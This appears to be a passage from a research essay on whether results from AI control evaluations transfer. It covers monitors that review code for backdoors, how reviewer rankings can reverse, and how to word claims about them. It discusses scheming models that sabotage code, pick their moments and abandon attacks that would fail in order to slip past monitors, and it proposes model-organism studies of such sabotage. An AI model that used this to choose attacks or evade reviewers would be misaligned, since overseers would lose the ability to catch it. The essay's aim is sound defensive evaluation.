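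These opposite errors don't cancel out, because they affect different decisions. A company would overestimate how many backdoors to expect in its code. But if it plans to withdraw the model at the first alarm, it mainly needs to know how likely the first attack is to go unnoticed, and it would underestimate that chance.

Giving an attacker better information doesn't always make things worse for the defender. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker with no advance information always attacks. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether either of two plans would work, it attacks only 72% of the time, because sometimes it learns that both would fail.

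### When a ranking transfers

Methodologists distinguish effect-generalization, which carries the size of an effect over to a new situation, from sign-generalization, which carries over only its direction. The claim "this reviewer catches 91.5% of backdoors" holds in a new situation only if the size stays the same, while "reviewer A catches more than reviewer B" needs only the sign of the difference to stay the same. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, call these properties exact external validity and sign-congruent external validity, and any result with the first also has the second.

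A ranking can still reverse if the reviewers have different strengths, for example if reviewer B is worse than A on small changes but better on large ones.

| | Small changes | Large changes | Test (90% small) | Real work (20% small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67% |
| Reviewer B | 88% | 75% | 86.7% | 77.6% |

A leads by almost five points on the test, but B is better for the company by more than ten. A is ahead only if more than about 68% of the backdoors are in small changes. If one reviewer had been better on both sizes, it would have led with any mixture of the two. It is therefore worth checking whether a reviewer wins on every kind of case before relying on its overall lead. A reviewer that wins on every kind tested could still lose on a kind the researchers left out.

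What the attacker knows can also change which defence works better. Brown and Cox imagine two possible attacks, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with 30%. The defender can protect heavily against the more promising attack or lightly against both. If the attacker has to choose without further information, it chooses the more promising attack, and on their figures heavy protection saves an expected 540,000 lives and light protection 480,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether that attack will work, it switches to the other when the first would fail. Light protection then saves an expected 576,000 lives, while heavy protection still saves 540,000.

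A reviewer tuned to catch a red team's best attack might do better than a broader reviewer in an experiment but worse in real use, if a scheming model can discard attack ideas that won't work. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the attacker behaviour the defender considers plausible. This rule can favour a reviewer that doesn't come first in any test.

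Researchers can make sign-generalization more convincing by deliberately varying the conditions. If reviewer A beats reviewer B with three different attackers, on small and large programs and with several kinds of flaw, A is more likely to beat B in a new situation. This assumes that the difference between the reviewers in the new situation lies within the range already measured. For an attacker moderately more skilled than those tested, researchers can make this assumption plausible by showing that A's lead stays steady as skill increases. They have less evidence for it with a scheming model, which may differ from every directed attacker in the same way.

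### Wording the claim

The company in the example might be tempted to write that its reviewer stops 91.5% of backdoors. The evidence supports something longer:

In a test on short programs, the reviewer caught 91.5% of the working backdoors that a model wrote on a red team's instructions, and falsely flagged 1% of honest programs. If attacks on our code had the same mix of small and large changes as our ordinary work, and the reviewer did as well on each size as it did in the test, it would catch about 67% of them. Because the test included few large changes, that figure could be between 50% and 81%. We have not tested the reviewer on changes that span several repositories, or on a model that attacks for its own reasons.

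The last sentence names what the numbers don't cover, and the "if" clause states what must be true for the 67% to hold. Someone who knows the company's repository can then dispute a particular assumption. A general warning about external validity would give them nothing specific to check.

A ranking needs less explanation. An adequate one would be, "We chose reviewer B because it caught more backdoors in large changes, which make up most of our work. Reviewer A would be better if attackers mostly used small changes." Showing that an attack is possible only requires describing the backdoor that got through and the kind of program it was in.

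A worst-case claim needs the most justification. Before the company says that the miss rate for a scheming model would be no higher than some figure, it has to explain why such a model could not be more skilled than the directed attacker, choose better moments to attack, or use a kind of flaw the test left out. If it can't, it should say that it can't put an upper limit on the miss rate.

### Studies that would test transfer

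Researchers could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. A good first step is to change one dimension at a time, for example by moving the test to a large repository while keeping the same attacker, reviewer and kinds of flaw. Any change in the miss rate beyond chance would then come from the new setting.

Comparing published experiments is a poor substitute because they usually differ in several ways at once. Slough and Tyson separate the difference between two studies' results into three parts:

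$$\text{difference in results} = \text{chance} + \text{difference in setting} + \text{difference in method}$$

We can learn about external validity by comparing studies only if they measure the same thing in the same way and compare the same treatments. Suppose that, on both contest problems and repositories, reviewer A misses 10% of backdoors when researchers allow 1% false alarms and 8% when they allow 5%, while reviewer B misses 15% and 4%. One team tests both reviewers on contest problems at 1% and finds A better. Another tests both on repositories at 5% and finds B better. The ranking changed only because the teams allowed different rates of false alarms, but a reader might conclude that it depends on the kind of code.

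Collecting more studies reduces the effect of chance, but Slough and Tyson prove that it doesn't remove differences in method. In each additional study with mismatched methods, the result could change direction for reasons unrelated to the setting.

Researchers who change one dimension at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. A more capable attacker might do no better than a weaker one on short programs, where neither has much room to hide a flaw, but much better in a large repository. After testing each change separately, researchers should test the more capable attacker in the large repository.

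The comparison most relevant to scheming would be between models told to sabotage code and models that do so without being told, on the same tasks. Researchers could collect the tasks on which a model organism sabotaged code without being told to, order another model of similar ability to attack on those tasks, and give both sets of programs to the same reviewer. The reviewer might, for example, miss 4% of the directed model's backdoors across all tasks, 15% on the tasks the organism chose, and 25% of the organism's own backdoors. The rise from 4% to 15% would show the effect of choosing the task, and the rise from 15% to 25% the effect of attacking differently.

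Such a study would require many runs because the model organism determines when it attacks. Collecting 200 attacks would take about 1,700 runs if it sabotages 12% of them, or 120,000 if it sabotages one in 600.

Researchers would also have to identify the attacks without relying on the reviewer they are testing, or they would never count the ones it misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, names the lack of data with fully verifiable labels of misbehaviour as a central difficulty in evaluating monitors. People would have to check a random sample of the model organism's unflagged programs, and some of the flaws in them would be honest mistakes rather than attacks.

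Finally, researchers could predict a result in a larger setting before they measure it. Using the figures above, they would write down that they expect the reviewer to catch 67% of backdoors in the company's repository, and how far off they expect to be. A result of 65% would support the reweighting, while a result of 40% would mean that they had left an important difference off their list. Explaining the 40% afterwards would show much less, since someone can always find a difference that accounts for a known result.

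Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, offer a way to decide how many conditions such a test needs. They define a study's external validity as the probability that two independent repeats of the same size would agree within a chosen tolerance:

$$E_n = P\big(\text{distance}(R_n, R'_n) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $R_n$ and $R'_n$ are the results of two repeats, each with $n$ randomly chosen conditions, such as repositories, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. How to measure the distance between the results depends on the question. A company might care whether the same reviewer comes first each time, or whether the whole ranking stays the same. Matteucci and Neumann prove that the distance shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many conditions. Researchers can therefore use a small pilot to estimate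 how many conditions they need.

They tried this on existing results from a comparison of 32 methods for preparing data, adding datasets ten at a time. After 20 datasets, they predicted that 13 would be enough for a 95% probability that two repeats would agree. Based on all 40 available results, the probability with 13 was 97.5%. The check wasn't fully independent, because the 40 included the 20 used for the prediction.

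Agreement between repeats can also be uninformative. Matteucci and Neumann compared language models and found that the rankings almost always agreed on some tasks. This can happen when most models fail nearly everything and tie. Two code reviewers would agree just as reliably if the backdoors were so obvious that both reviewers caught them all.

The method's results apply to the pool from which researchers draw their conditions, and they extend to new conditions only if the pool is representative of them. A study of 40 repositories with a directed attacker in each could show that a ranking would hold in another 40 of the same kind. To learn whether the ranking holds for other attackers, researchers would also have to test several directed models and several kinds of model organism, and try to predict each new attacker's results from those of the attackers already tested.
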